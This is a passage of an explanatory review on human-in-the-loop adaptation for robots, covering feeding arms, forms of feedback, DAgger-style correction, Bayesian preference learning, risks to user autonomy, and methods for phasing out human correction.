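# Human-in-the-loop adaptation for robots: scale, contradictory feedback and whether users must stay involved

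## What human-in-the-loop adaptation is and how a robot learns from feedback

In human-in-the-loop adaptation, a robot changes its behaviour while a person guides or validates the change at certain points through explicit feedback. The person might correct a movement, rate a result, choose between two options or approve a step before the robot takes it. The method exists because engineers cannot foresee every kitchen, road or patient a robot will encounter, and because two people often want different things from the same machine. Baraka, Idrees and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Interactive Robot Learning*, argue that pre-training will not be enough and that robots will always need some tuning to their users' preferences. Other researchers hope that people will only need to correct robots for a limited period. Researchers disagree about how long a person has to stay involved, in which decisions,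 and who that person should be.

### An arm that feeds a person

Nanavati, Gordon and colleagues built a robot arm that feeds people who cannot lift a spoon, and tested it outside the laboratory (*Lessons Learned from Designing and Evaluating a Robot-assisted Feeding System*, 2025). Five people with motor impairments, and one man with quadriplegia who had helped design the system, each ate a meal with it in an office, a conference room or a cafeteria. The co-designer then used it at home for ten meals over five days.

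For each bite, the arm moves above the plate and sends a camera picture to the user's phone or tablet. The user picks a point on the food, the software outlines three candidate pieces, and the user confirms one. A program chooses one of seven fork motions, and the arm picks up the piece. By default, the arm then waits for the user, finds the user's face, brings the fork to the mouth, waits again and withdraws. The user can set how close the fork stops and how fast it moves near the mouth, and can replace the waiting with an "auto-continue" setting. The user can also pause the arm or steer it by hand at any time.

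Each wait is a key decision point, a moment when the robot waits for, or is open to, a person's decision about what it does or learns. Most of these inputs direct the arm without teaching it anything. A pause changes the current bite, but it changes the next one only if the software keeps it as evidence of what the user wants. During use, this arm learns which fork motion suits which food. The man who used it at home didn't want a say in everything. He spent time adjusting the arm's resting positions, but he said "Totally automate that" when the researchers discussed letting him edit the robot's model of the obstacles around him.

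*FEAST* (Jenamani, Silver and colleagues, 2025) describes a second feeding arm, designed after interviews with 21 people who need help with eating. The interviews produced 46 types of request, and people's preferences differed widely. One person wanted the robot to move as fast as possible until just before it reached the mouth, while another, who has a tracheostomy, has to eat slowly. One wanted the robot to pick the bites during social meals, but another said that hitting a switch and then waiting took away the feeling of control. Another expected the right settings to change as a disease progressed. The finished arm therefore has a speed setting (low, medium or high) and a setting for whether it asks before acting. A user can say "The robot is too slow right now", and a language model turns the sentence into a proposed change of settings. The software checks the change against a permitted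 range, applies it and tells the user what it did. Such adaptability is still rare. *Robot-Assisted Social Dining as a White Glove Service* (2026) reports good results for the safety and comfort of feeding robots in real settings, but lists cost, complexity and limited adaptability as remaining barriers.

### Customisation, adaptation and personalisation

Robots change their behaviour in several ways, and researchers use the terms for these changes loosely. *Responsible Personalisation* (Andriella, Rezzani and colleagues, 2026) classifies these changes by who starts them, how they come about and how far they reach.

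In customisation, the user chooses the robot's settings. If the user of the feeding arm selects "low" speed, the speed stays low until they change it in the menu. This is transparent, but it takes effort and favours people with the time and confidence to work through settings.

Adaptation is the robot's response to its surroundings. For example, a feeding robot's arm finds the user's head and brings the fork to where it is now. The robot would do the same for anyone, so it needs no memory of this person.

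Personalisation adds that memory by keeping what the robot infers about one person in a user model, which is its estimate of that person's preferences, abilities or habits. For example, a robot arm has personalised its behaviour if it has learned from past meals that a user likes a slow approach and now slows down without being asked.

Andriella and colleagues introduce human-in-the-loop adaptation as a remedy for adaptation built around an "average" user. They add that human-in-the-loop mechanisms cut across all three categories, which classify changes by where they come from and not by whether a person was involved. With the feeding arm, for example, a user can approve a setting that the software proposes, correct the arm's reaction to a badly placed plate, or answer a question that updates the user model.

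The same authors say the method can help to preserve user autonomy, make the robot's behaviour more transparent, and limit bias and over-reliance. They also list its problems. Waiting for people slows the robot and may not scale. Feedback can be contradictory and can change over time. It is unclear whether users' engagement fades or whether they have to stay involved. Human input also raises questions about privacy and about who is accountable for a decision that a machine and an identifiable person made together.

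"Autonomy" can refer to the user or the robot. User autonomy is a person's capacity and opportunity to decide and act for themselves. Robot autonomy is the degree to which a robot acts without human input while it runs. The two can conflict, but an arm that works well alone can also free its user from waiting for a caregiver. Sense of agency is a person's feeling of controlling their actions and the results. The interviewee who disliked pressing a switch and waiting had a choice but did not feel in control. Shared autonomy is control that blends the person's commands with the robot's, as when a user pushes a joystick roughly towards the plate and the software straightens the path.

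### User, expert and operator

The human in the loop may be a user, an expert or an operator. The user lives or works with the robot. The expert knows the task; an occupational therapist, for example, knows about safe eating. The operator is paid to supervise or steer the robot, often remotely.

The feeding arm involves all three roles. The user eats, and in Nanavati and colleagues' home trial an occupational therapist helped work out what the user wanted from his meals. The researchers did the operator's work of watching the software, restarting code, moving plates and straightening the fork. They stepped in at least once during each of the six meals outside the home, and ten times during one of them. Caregivers, who fit none of the roles neatly, prepared some of the food and refilled the plate, and one put a cap on the user's head after reflections from his forehead interfered with the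 face detector.

A single study can involve both a user who gives feedback and an operator who controls the robot. *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning* (2026) asked people with paralysis to say in their own words how fast a kitchen robot should move, how often it should announce itself and how far away it should stop. A hidden operator steered the robot's arm throughout, so although the users' feedback was real, they were partly judging the operator's skill.

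The distinction matters because much of the engineering literature uses "expert" to mean anyone who can do the task well. When such a paper reports that a robot needs fewer expert corrections, this shows that the robot has become more skilled, but not that the person being fed no longer needs a say. Skill with a fork doesn't determine whether that person wants to eat slowly tonight.

### Forms of feedback

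Baraka and colleagues distinguish four kinds of feedback: demonstrations, corrections, evaluations and rankings. They add natural language, which can express any of the four. Care robots also rely heavily on plain approval.

| Form | With the feeding arm | What it tells the robot | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | The person steers the fork through a whole bite | One acceptable way to do the task, step by step | Covers few situations; the teacher must be able to do the task |
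| Intervention | The person takes control as the fork drifts towards the cheek | Where the robot was going wrong and how to recover | Someone has to notice in time |
| Rating | "Good" or "bad" after a bite | How well it went | Does not say what to change; varies with attention |
| Comparison | The person picks the slow or the fast approach | Which option the person values more | Both options may be bad |
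| Language | "Don't come from the left" | A wish, sometimes with its reason | The robot must tie the words to its own movements |
| Approval | The person presses "go" before the fork moves in | This step is acceptable now | Little about what would have been better |

In an intervention, a person takes control from the robot to correct it. Demonstration is limited in this setting because someone who cannot lift a spoon can only show a robot how to do it by steering the robot.

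A robot can interpret all these different signals in the same way. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) treats every piece of feedback as a choice from a set of options. In a comparison, the person sees both options. With other kinds of feedback, the robot has to supply the alternatives. A user who hits the stop button could have done nothing, so the press counts as a preference for the movement so far followed by stillness over the movement the robot was about to make. A user who pushes the arm aside could have pushed it in any other direction. *Towards Robots that Learn from Humans* (Losey, 2025) handles drawings, videos and corrections similarly, by comparing what the person did with what they could have done instead.

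The weakness is that the set the robot supplies may be wrong. Jenamani and colleagues' arm picks up the next piece of food if the user presses nothing for ten seconds. A learning system that counted that silence as approval would be assuming that the user was watching, had no objection and could have reached the button. But the user may have been laughing at a friend's joke and not made a choice at all.

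Bıyık (2025) points out in *Training Robots with Natural and Lightweight Human Feedback* that comparisons and ratings take little effort to give, but each carries little information, so a robot may need many more of them than it would need demonstrations. To reduce that number, Bıyık's group has the robot pick the comparison whose answer should reduce its uncertainty most, and reports a tenfold gain in data efficiency over earlier methods. Learning preferences from language feedback was almost twice as fast as learning them from comparisons, since the person watches one movement instead of two and decides which aspect to comment on.

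### Learning from corrections

A policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that maps what the robot senses to what it does. The simplest way to train one with human help, called behavioural cloning, is to record a person's demonstrations and adjust the network until its output matches the person's action in each recorded situation.

A robot that learns only by copying an expert's demonstrations can compound its errors, as *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) shows. Suppose the policy errs with probability ε in the situations the expert visits, and the task takes T steps. One error may put the robot in a situation the expert never visited, where it has no examples to follow and is likely to err again. In the worst case, the expected number of mistakes grows as T²ε. With ε = 0.01 and T = 100, that is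 100 mistakes, one at every step. If errors did not compound, the expected number would be Tε, which is one.

Their remedy is DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation":

1. Record the expert doing the task and train a first policy on the recording.
2. Run that policy and note the situations it reaches, including the bad ones.
3. Ask the expert what the right action would have been in each of them.
4. Add the answers to all the earlier data and train a new policy on the whole collection.
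5. Repeat from step 2, and keep the policy that performs best in testing.

The robot thus gets examples for the situations its own mistakes lead to. Ross and colleagues prove that, with enough rounds, the robot's total penalty for mistakes exceeds the expert's by an amount that grows as uTε instead of T²ε. ε is the error rate of the best policy the method could have found for the situations the robot reached, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the penalty if the expert acts correctly from then on. u is small if the worst mistake is missing a pea with the fork, but if one slip can tip over the bowl and end the meal, u can be as large as T and the advantage disappears.

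Step 3 suits a computer program better than a person. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018), in *HG-DAgger*, observe that people steer by feeling how a machine responds. In plain DAgger, the machine may ignore the expert's command or switch between the expert and the policy from one instant to the next. This feels to the person like a lag in the controls, so they overcorrect, and the robot learns from the overcorrections.

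Their human-gated version lets the expert decide when to switch control. The policy runs until the expert sees trouble and takes over. The expert then has sole control until the robot is back in a safe state. The software records only these recoveries, adds them to the data and retrains the policy. Kelly and colleagues tested the method on a car that had to weave between stationary cars on a two-lane road. They trained a first policy on 10,000 recorded actions and refined it over five rounds of up to 2,000 more each. In simulation, the human-gated policy learned faster than plain DAgger or behavioural cloning, and it collided and left the road less often. Plain DAgger became unstable in the later rounds. The final human-gated round yielded fewer corrections than planned because the policy had improved enough to need fewer.

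People who want to phase out human correction hope that the robot will need less of it as it learns. The usual measure is the intervention rate, the share of running time or of episodes in which a person intervenes. A falling rate can mean that the robot has improved or that the person has stopped watching. Human-gated learning depends on constant watching, and Kelly and colleagues warn against using this method wherever a person cannot quickly spot danger and react.

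DAgger is still used for vision-language-action policies, which are large networks that turn camera images and an instruction into movement. In *TimelyDAgger* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026), the robot decides when to call for help, so the supervisor does not have to watch it. A request for feedback or help that the robot initiates is called a query.

Neither version of DAgger helps much when teachers disagree. According to *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, a network with a single fixed output learns the average of conflicting examples if training penalises squared error, and the median if it penalises absolute error. If half the recorded bites pass to the left of a water glass and half to the right, the average path goes through the glass. Networks that can represent several distinct behaviours avoid the collision, but they still don't record which path this user prefers,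 or why.

### Learning from choices

Preference inference goes after the "why". It assumes that the person assigns each way of acting a value, called its reward, and it estimates these values from the person's choices. People do not always pick what they value most, so the standard model makes the choice a matter of probability:

P(choose A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(R_A − R_B)))

R_A and R_B are the rewards of the two options, and β measures how reliably the person picks the better one. At β = 0 the person picks at random, and as β grows they come to pick the better option nearly every time. This is the two-option case of the Boltzmann or "noisy-choice" model that Jeon and colleagues apply to all forms of feedback. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) traces models of this kind to psychology and economics, and notes that the Boltzmann version has critics.

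Suppose the feeding arm is learning whether its user prefers the fork to approach slowly or fast. It starts by giving each hypothesis a probability of 0.50. If β = 2 and the preferred speed is worth 1 more than the other, a user who prefers slow will answer "slow" with probability 1/(1 + exp(−2)) = 0.88 and "fast" with probability 0.12. For a user who prefers fast, these probabilities are reversed.

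The user answers "slow". Bayes' rule weighs each hypothesis by how well it predicted the answer:

0.50 × 0.88 / (0.50 × 0.88 + 0.50 × 0.12) = 0.88

The robot now gives "prefers slow" a probability of 0.88. The next day it asks again and the user answers "fast":

0.88 × 0.12 / (0.88 × 0.12 + 0.12 × 0.88) = 0.50

After two answers, the estimate is back where it began. The user may have pressed the wrong button on one of the two days, or may have changed their mind overnight, in which case both answers were correct and the robot should now drive fast. The model cannot distinguish these cases because it assumes one fixed preference and treats every departure from it as noise. It also ignores when the answers were given. Ten "slow" answers in March followed by ten "fast" answers in April also produce an estimate of 0.50, although any caregiver would conclude that something had happened around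 the end of March. Preference drift is change over time in what a person wants, as distinct from error in how they express it, and a robot needs a richer model than this one to detect it.

What the robot learns also depends heavily on β, which was assumed in the example. A robot that sets β = 5 would be 99 per cent sure after a single answer. If the user's true β is 0.5, because the buttons are hard to hit or the difference hardly matters to them, that answer is wrong 38 per cent of the time. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) found that overestimating β is especially harmful, and that a robot does better when it estimates β from the person's behaviour.

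Asking users and updating from their answers can work well when the choices are richer. *Coloring Between the Lines* (2025) tested a learning system for feeding robots on people who judged meals online. Before each meal, they compared two sets of choices, covering such things as the dip, the signal that the user is ready and whether the robot should speak. After giving feedback on the first meal, they preferred the learning system's choices to those of a version that did not personalise, and the system predicted their answers better as the meals went on. However, the participants were not eating, and their preferences had little time to change over a short run of imagined meals.

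### Three views of the human's role

Researchers hold three views on how long people should stay in the loop. The first is that users should remain involved at key decision points for as long as the robot runs, because some choices about their lives are theirs to make, however well the robot can predict them. The second treats human correction as a stage of training, in which the robot learns from corrections and people withdraw as its policy improves. The third is that the robot should act alone and ask for help only when it is uncertain about its skill or what the user wants. These views differ on five questions: how many robots one person can support; why human feedback contradicts itself and what a robot can do about it; how preferences change and whether a robot can ever stop asking; whether people keep giving feedback over weeks and months; and whether their continued involvement protects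 user autonomy and reduces bias.

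## The case for keeping users at key decision points

The first view is that users should keep certain decisions for as long as the robot runs, as much to preserve their authority as to improve its accuracy. They don't have to watch every movement. Baraka and colleagues compare such a robot to an apprentice, who refines skills by working with people, rather than a tool whose abilities never change. They also warn that enthusiasm for huge pre-collected datasets is pushing aside research on this kind of learning.

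The case for keeping users at key decision points is that too much help erodes user autonomy and that a user model tends to confirm its own predictions when nobody checks it.

### How help can erode user autonomy

Andriella and colleagues define erosion of user autonomy as a gradual loss of the capacity, opportunity or motivation to decide and act independently. It can happen without coercion and when the robot is working properly. Suppose a feeding arm starts to choose each bite after a few weeks because it usually predicts what the user wants. Correcting an occasional poor choice takes more effort than eating the bite, so the user stops choosing. They then pay less attention to what the arm is doing, a problem that automation researchers call being "out of the loop". With less practice at deciding, they also grow less sure of their own judgement. In rehabilitation, where effort is the treatment,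 users can lose physical skill as well.

Meanwhile, the arm's logs show shorter meals, fewer corrections and less work for the user. They look the same whether the user is satisfied or has given up. If the designers wrote the software to improve these measures, it will respond by taking over a little more, an effect that the ordinary complaint about convenience making people lazy leaves out. Andriella and colleagues conclude that researchers have to measure users' skills and confidence separately, over months, because the robot's own measures will count a loss of either as a success. They add that the damage may only show when the robot breaks down or someone takes it away, and a user who has stopped making decisions suddenly has to start again.

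The evidence for this sequence is patchy. Andriella and colleagues take much of it from other fields, such as research on teaching software, where too much automated support can make students passive. They also mention a care-home resident who refused to sleep without Paro, a robotic seal, but that case shows attachment more than lost skill. They acknowledge that the long-term effects of adaptive robots have been little studied, and the experiments on users' sense of agency discussed later only partly address this.

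One objection is that a person who cannot lift a spoon loses no skill when an arm lifts it for them, and the man who told researchers to "totally automate" the obstacle model gave up nothing he cared about. Andriella and colleagues can accept this because they distinguish support, which makes a person more able to act, from substitution, which replaces the person's judgement. A robot that moves the fork is supporting its user, but one that decides what they eat and when they have had enough is substituting for them. The argument therefore protects only some decisions, and it depends on someone working out which ones matter to the particular user.

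### How a user model confirms its own guesses

A robot has almost no data about a new user, so its software has to base its first guess on data from other people. If those people are chosen because they share the user's age, sex or diagnosis, the guess is a stereotype. The robot then offers options based on that guess, the user responds to those options, and the software counts the response as evidence that the guess was right.

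Imagine a feeding arm with a new user who is eighty and loves hot sauce. Most of the arm's earlier users of that age wanted their food plain, so the software starts with a probability of 0.80 that this one does too. The arm brings plain bites and the user eats them, because they are hungry and the only alternative is to eat nothing. The software assumes that someone who likes plain food accepts a plain meal 95 per cent of the time, and that someone who likes sauce accepts it only 50 per cent of the time. After one meal, Bayes' rule gives:

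0.80 × 0.95 / (0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.50) = 0.88

After five such meals, the estimate is 0.99. But the meals carried no information, because this user would have eaten the plain food either way. If the software had assumed 95 per cent for both kinds of user, the estimate would have stayed at 0.80.

Now suppose that before the first meal the arm had asked, "With sauce or without?" Using the same figures as in the earlier example about speed, a person gives the answer that matches their real preference 88 per cent of the time. The user says "with sauce", and the estimate becomes:

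0.80 × 0.12 / (0.80 × 0.12 + 0.20 × 0.88) = 0.35

One question ended the loop because it let the user do something the model did not expect. The same answer has less effect if the question comes after the five plain meals. It lowers the estimate only from 0.99 to 0.93, and the user has to ask for sauce three times before the software favours it. If the screen showed the software's guess ("You prefer plain food") with a button to delete it, the user could correct it in one step.

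Andriella and colleagues point out that the usual checks fail here because the robot predicts its user accurately and its confidence rises, as engineers hope. They recommend that robots keep trying alternatives and asking about old assumptions for as long as they are in use. They make an exception for people who find surprises distressing, including some autistic children, for whom a robot should introduce new things gradually and with a caregiver's help.

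The bias argument supports the first view less than it may seem to, because the arm could have broken the loop without asking the user, by putting sauce on one bite and watching what happened. The argument does show that someone or something has to look outside the predicted range, and that the robot's confidence is a bad guide to when to do so. A robot that asked only when its estimate was uncertain would not have asked at 0.99. Users' answers may not reduce bias in practice, since users and caregivers have prejudices too.

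### Which decisions to keep

Andriella and colleagues' recommendations suggest four points at which a person could keep control over what a robot learns and how it uses what it learns. At each point, the person's approval means little unless they have certain information.

| Decision | With the feeding arm | What the user has to know |
|---|---|---|
| What the robot may learn | Whether it may record how much they eat and how quickly they tire | What the sensors record, who can see it, and what the software can work out from it |
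| Which inference to accept | Whether "prefers plain food" is right | What the software concluded, and from which meals |
| When the robot may act unasked | Whether it may bring the next bite without a signal | What it will do, what it will do if they don't respond, and how to stop it |
| When to reset the user model | Whether to start afresh after an illness or a change of medicine | What the reset deletes, and what stays in an archive |

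Consent forms usually cover recording but not the conclusions drawn from it. Someone who agrees to a camera at mealtimes may not realise that software can combine the pictures with the timing of their bites to infer that they are depressed or getting weaker. Andriella and colleagues therefore want robots to show what they infer as well as what they collect, and to let people adjust both for each activity instead of accepting or refusing everything at once. They also want a person's approval before a robot starts any behaviour that might make its user less independent, such as giving unnecessary reminders.

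Resetting matters because a user model can stop fitting the person who uses the robot. The user may have changed, or a care home may pass the arm to a new resident with the last resident's model still in place. Some designs gradually give old observations less weight, so the user doesn't have to notice that the model is out of date, but this also takes the decision to reset away from them.

To give approval, users also need time and a reasonable understanding of the robot. Baraka and colleagues consider it desirable that people can tell what they are expected to do when a robot is learning and why it acts as it does. They distinguish robots that leave the person to step in, robots that ask the person questions, and robots that allow both. Keeping users at decision points requires both, because a user who has allowed the arm to bring food unasked must still be able to interrupt it, and users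 can't object to an inference they don't know about until the robot shows it to them.

### Two robots that experts taught on the job

Two studies tested this kind of involvement outside the laboratory, though with experts making the decisions. They used a method called SPARC (Supervised Progressively Autonomous Robot Competencies). At first the expert chooses every action on a tablet. The robot learns from these choices and begins to suggest actions, which the expert can accept or cancel. If the expert does nothing, the robot carries out the suggestion after a short delay.

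In 2019, Senft, Lemaignan and colleagues tested the method in two English primary schools (*Teaching robots social autonomy from in situ human guidance*). Children aged eight to ten played a game on a large touchscreen in which they kept ten animals alive by working out what each one ate. A small humanoid robot could encourage them, remind them of the rules or move an animal closer to its food. It chose from 655 possible actions using 210 measurements. A psychology PhD student who did not know how the learning software worked taught the robot for a little over three hours while it played with 25 children. Another 25 children then played with the trained robot running on its own, and 25 more had a robot that gave instructions but no help.

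The robot running alone used only actions the teacher had demonstrated. It used them in different proportions but matched the teacher's timing for each type. Children with either helpful robot discovered more of the links between animals and food than children with the passive one, but scores on the knowledge tests rose by similar amounts in all three groups. Senft and colleagues concede that they compared the trained robot with no help at all, so a robot choosing at random might have done as well.

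The numbers of suggestions the teacher accepted, suggestions she rejected and actions she started herself stayed roughly constant from the first child to the last. The researchers had predicted that she would accept more suggestions and make fewer choices herself as the robot improved. In her diary, however, she did describe a change. In the third session she was "dismissing robot's suggestion more than I actually want to", because suggestions arrived faster than she could judge them. By the twelfth she was letting many through and said the work had become easy, though she still tended to block suggestions "even when they are valid". The study then removed her from the decisions.

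Winkle, Lemaignan and colleagues (2020), in *In-Situ Learning from a Domain Expert*, gave a fitness instructor a larger role. He spent 12.5 hours with the researchers deciding what an exercise robot should do, what it should measure and what his own tablet should show. The robot, a human-sized Pepper, stood beside a treadmill in a university gym and coached people through Couch to 5km, a British health service programme that builds up to a 30-minute run over 27 sessions. Ten people took part and one dropped out. The instructor taught the robot as they trained, choosing when it should praise them, joke or tell them to speed up. Towards the end, the robot ran 28 sessions with the remaining nine (32 according to a later account of the study), and the instructor approved every action it suggested.

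For comparison, the instructor also helped to write a set of fixed rules for the robot. He left out jokes and "speed up" because he could not say in general when they were safe. With the runner in front of him, he could choose the right moment, and the taught robot learned some of this timing. It responded differently to two runners who needed different kinds of support, whereas the rule-based robot treated them almost identically. But the taught robot did not learn when to keep quiet. Its software offered a suggestion at every opportunity, so the researchers limited it to one every 30 seconds in the sessions it ran alone.

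The design handled silence more carefully than the feeding arm that picks up food after ten seconds without a response. The software scored a suggestion 1 when the instructor accepted it, −1 when he refused it, and 0 when it went ahead because he hadn't responded, so his silence did not count as approval.

In *LEADOR*, Winkle, Senft and Lemaignan (2021) look back on both studies and describe how the instructor's job changed. As the runs got harder, he spent more time stretching with each person at the end of a session and let the robot start warming up the next person. When he asked for a cool-down period, the researchers added it and he taught the robot how to handle it. This is a good argument for keeping an expert available, since the earlier data didn't cover the cool-down, but it doesn't show that he had to approve every action.

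The studies give some support to people who want to phase correction out. Both experts were still rejecting many suggestions when training ended, yet both judged the robot's behaviour acceptable when it then ran alone. Winkle and colleagues can't tell how far the suggestions influenced the experts, or whether the experts would have found the rejected actions wrong afterwards. The instructor himself said that the robot might say something he wouldn't have said and still not be wrong. If experts reject acceptable actions, the number of rejections is a poor measure of how much a robot still needs an expert.

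The children and runners had much less say than the experts. The runners reported how they felt on a tablet, but the instructor decided how the robot should respond, and the children did not know that anyone was teaching the robot. Winkle and colleagues call leaving these people out of the design process a key limitation. They suggest that an older person could teach a care robot at home, because they know best what help they want. Neither study tested this. The two studies show that non-engineers can teach a robot in a real school or gym, which the first view requires, but they leave open whether the person receiving the help should keep any decisions.

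### When needs and wishes conflict

Keeping the user in charge is easy to defend when the choice is whether to have sauce. Andriella and colleagues describe a harder case, in which a person with diabetes asks a robot for one ice lolly after another. Fetching them may help the person harm themselves, but refusing overrules an adult's decision about what to eat in their own home. A person who can't get to the freezer also has no way around the refusal.

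Andriella and colleagues want experts, users and ethicists to agree in advance on how a robot should act in such cases. They think a robot can earn trust by respecting a user's wish even when the wish isn't the best choice, and that a robot that regularly overrides its user will make that person feel controlled. Even with a written agreement, a user may accept a limit in January and reject it in June, and somebody then has to decide which decision counts.

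One partial answer is to let an expert set limits and let the user choose within them. In a physical therapy robot that Baraka and colleagues imagine, a qualified therapist prescribes the exercises, and the patient can adapt them by telling the robot that a movement hurts or that they prefer another technique. This works as long as both accept the limits. It becomes harder when more people are involved, because a spouse, a nurse and a daughter may each have a reasonable claim to instruct the robot. The first view has no general rule for such disputes, but it does rule out a robot that settles them by itself without telling anyone.

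### What it costs

Every decision point takes time, as Andriella and colleagues concede. If a user spends five seconds approving each of 40 bites, the approvals take more than three minutes of the meal. Approving a type of action once, as with the feeding arm's "auto-continue" setting, avoids some of the delay, but the user then no longer decides on each bite.

Human feedback is also personal data. A record of what someone approved, refused and changed their mind about can reveal a lot about their health and habits, and a robot that moves around a shared home will collect information about visitors who never agreed to it. Andriella and colleagues want users to be able to delete such records, but they also want robots to keep logs so that investigators can find out what went wrong after an accident. Both proposals are sensible, but they can conflict, because a user who deletes their history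 of corrections may also delete evidence that the robot ignored those corrections.

Responsibility also becomes less clear when a robot learns from its user. Baraka and colleagues observe that there is no sharp line between developer and user, because both shape what the robot does. They compare the engineers' design to an online platform and the teaching to the content people post on it. Engineers can block some harmful lessons, such as how to use a weapon, but others call for judgement, and the problem grows if robots share skills taught by strangers. A company could also try to shift responsibility to a user who pressed "yes", even if the screen never explained what they were agreeing to.

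Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. An amendment postponed the Act's high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others. The EU's machinery law, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), applies from 20 January 2027. According to the European Parliament's summary of that law, *Regulation on machinery products*, an outside body must assess any safety component whose behaviour evolves through machine learning, and any machine with such a safety system built in. This rule would cover a learning system that keeps a feeding robot's fork from hitting the user's face, but probably not one that only learns how the user likes their sauce.

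## The case for phasing human correction out

Many robot engineers treat human correction as a temporary aid and judge training a success when nobody needs to correct the robot any more. In this research, the corrections come from experts or operators, not users, and concern how the robot does a predefined job, such as folding a shirt. The case for phasing these corrections out has become much stronger since 2022. Robots can now keep improving after the corrections stop, and some outperform people who steer the same robots by hand.

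### Sirius and the value of a takeover

*Robot Learning on the Job* (Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues, 2022) presents an early and unusually explicit version of this view. Its system, Sirius, is designed both to make the robot's own policy as good as possible and to minimise the human's workload, which the paper defines as the expected amount of intervention. Phasing out human correction is therefore part of the system's purpose.

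Sirius works in rounds. The robot starts with a policy trained on a few demonstrations and does its job while an operator watches and takes over when something goes wrong. Meanwhile, a computer trains the next policy on everything recorded so far. Ordinary behavioural cloning would copy all the recorded actions equally, but Sirius looks for the policy that maximises the average of

w(s, a) × log π(a | s)

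Here s is a recorded situation, a is the action taken in it, π(a | s) is the probability that the policy gives to that action, and w is a weight. Human takeovers get a high weight because they show what to do where the robot was failing. The robot's actions just before a takeover get a very low weight, since the operator evidently thought they were leading to failure. If a feeding arm's fork drifts towards the user's cheek and a caregiver steers it back, the robot should learn the recovery and not the drift. The timing of a takeover is therefore also feedback, but if the operator reacts late, some of the drift will be treated as acceptable.

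Liu and colleagues tested Sirius on two simulated and two real tasks. Its policies beat the best earlier methods by 8 per cent in simulation and 27 per cent on real robots. The operator had less correcting to do but still had to watch all the time, as in human-gated DAgger. The researchers accepted this because they wanted every job to succeed.

### From copying people to practising

A robot that only copies people can at best match them. Reinforcement learning removes this limit by letting the robot practise the task, receive a reward when it succeeds, and adjust its policy to earn more.

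*Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes HIL-SERL, a system that combines practice with correction. An operator first steers the robot to collect about 200 examples of success and 1,000 of failure, which takes around five minutes. These examples are used to train a classifier, a small network that judges from camera images whether the task is complete. The operator then records 20 to 30 demonstrations, and the robot starts practising, receiving a reward whenever the classifier detects success. When the robot gets stuck or is about to go wrong, the operator takes over with a 3D mouse.

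The software keeps one store of human demonstrations and another of practice. It puts human takeovers in both, but the robot's own actions only in the practice store. Each round of training draws equally from the two stores, so the corrections get more weight than their number would give them. The robot can still improve on them because it learns which actions lead to reward, not just which actions a person took. It also learns to finish quickly because later rewards count for less. If a reward's value is multiplied by 0.98 at each step, success after 50 steps is worth 0.36 and success after 100 steps is worth 0.13.

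The robots learned tasks such as inserting memory cards, assembling a car dashboard and fitting a timing belt. They succeeded in all 100 test trials on every individual task, mostly after one to two and a half hours of training, although the timing belt took six. Policies that only imitated people succeeded 49.7 per cent of the time on average and took 9.6 seconds per task, compared with 5.4 seconds for Luo and colleagues' method. For most of these comparisons, Luo and colleagues trained the imitation policies using human-gated DAgger, with about as many corrections as their own method received.

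In the plotted training runs, the share of time steps in which operators intervened fell to zero with reinforcement learning but did not fall steadily with human-gated DAgger. The operators deliberately intervened less as training went on, so the success rates in the separate test trials are the stronger evidence.

The corrections still mattered during training. When Luo and colleagues gave the robot 200 demonstrations but no corrections, it never assembled the dashboard and inserted the memory card in only 48 per cent of trials, though it learned to flip an object in a pan every time. So only some skills need a corrector during training, and none of these three tasks needed one afterwards.

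### RECAP: learning from good and bad attempts

In *π*0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) trained a large vision-language-action policy through practice on longer jobs, such as making espresso, folding laundry and assembling boxes. They developed their method, RECAP, at the company Physical Intelligence. People label each attempt as a success or a failure and reset the scene afterwards. An expert also watches some attempts and takes over when necessary.

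The labels train a second network to predict how many steps remain until success. Each step costs the robot 1 and a failed attempt costs a large extra penalty. The software then compares what the network predicted before a stretch of movement with what happened:

advantage = rewards during the stretch + predicted value afterwards − predicted value before

Suppose the network predicts that a shirt needs another 100 steps, a value of −100. Ten steps later it predicts 80. The advantage is −10 − 80 + 100 = 10, so the robot is ten steps ahead of the first prediction. If the sleeve had slipped and the new prediction were 95, the advantage would be −5. The software marks an action "positive" if its advantage passes a threshold and "negative" otherwise, then trains the policy on both kinds with the marks attached. When the robot works, the software prompts the policy for "positive" actions. The robot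 can therefore learn from a bad attempt without copying it. Human corrections are always marked "positive", which assumes that experts correct well.

On the espresso task and the harder laundry task, RECAP more than doubled successes per hour and roughly halved the failure rate, compared with a version trained without this practice. One robot made espresso for 13 hours. Amin and colleagues used corrections for only some tasks. Box assembly took two rounds of training, each with 600 unaided attempts and 360 in which an expert could step in. On the simpler laundry task, the robot's output rose by half over two rounds without any corrections.

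Amin and colleagues found takeovers useful for fixing large mistakes but poor for refining details such as speed, because intervening disrupts the robot and even experts do it inconsistently. This is a better argument for phasing correction out than cost alone, because once a robot is skilled enough, the person correcting it may have little left to teach it. Amin and colleagues still call their system "not fully autonomous", since it needs people for labels, resets and interventions.

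### Collective Experience Learning

*Learning from Fleet Experience* (Yu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) is the most ambitious attempt to do without human correction. In its approach, Collective Experience Learning, many robots pool their experience and all run a policy trained on it. The largest group had 96 robots.

Experts came first. They demonstrated each of five tasks, which gave an average success rate of 36.3 per cent, and then corrected the robots through human-gated DAgger, which raised it to 81.0 per cent. After that they stopped supplying actions altogether. The robots continued as follows:

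1. The robots attempt the task unaided, and an operator marks each attempt as a success or a failure. The successes go into a shared collection.
2. A network turns each recorded moment into numbers that describe what the cameras show and how the robot's joints are positioned.
3. For each failure, the software takes up to three seconds of the recording, ending a third of a second before the attempt ended. It searches the successes for similar stretches, allowing for differences in speed, then keeps the ten closest and adds a second on either side.
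4. The software retrains the policy on successful actions, drawing more often on the stretches it found. The robots receive the new policy and carry on.

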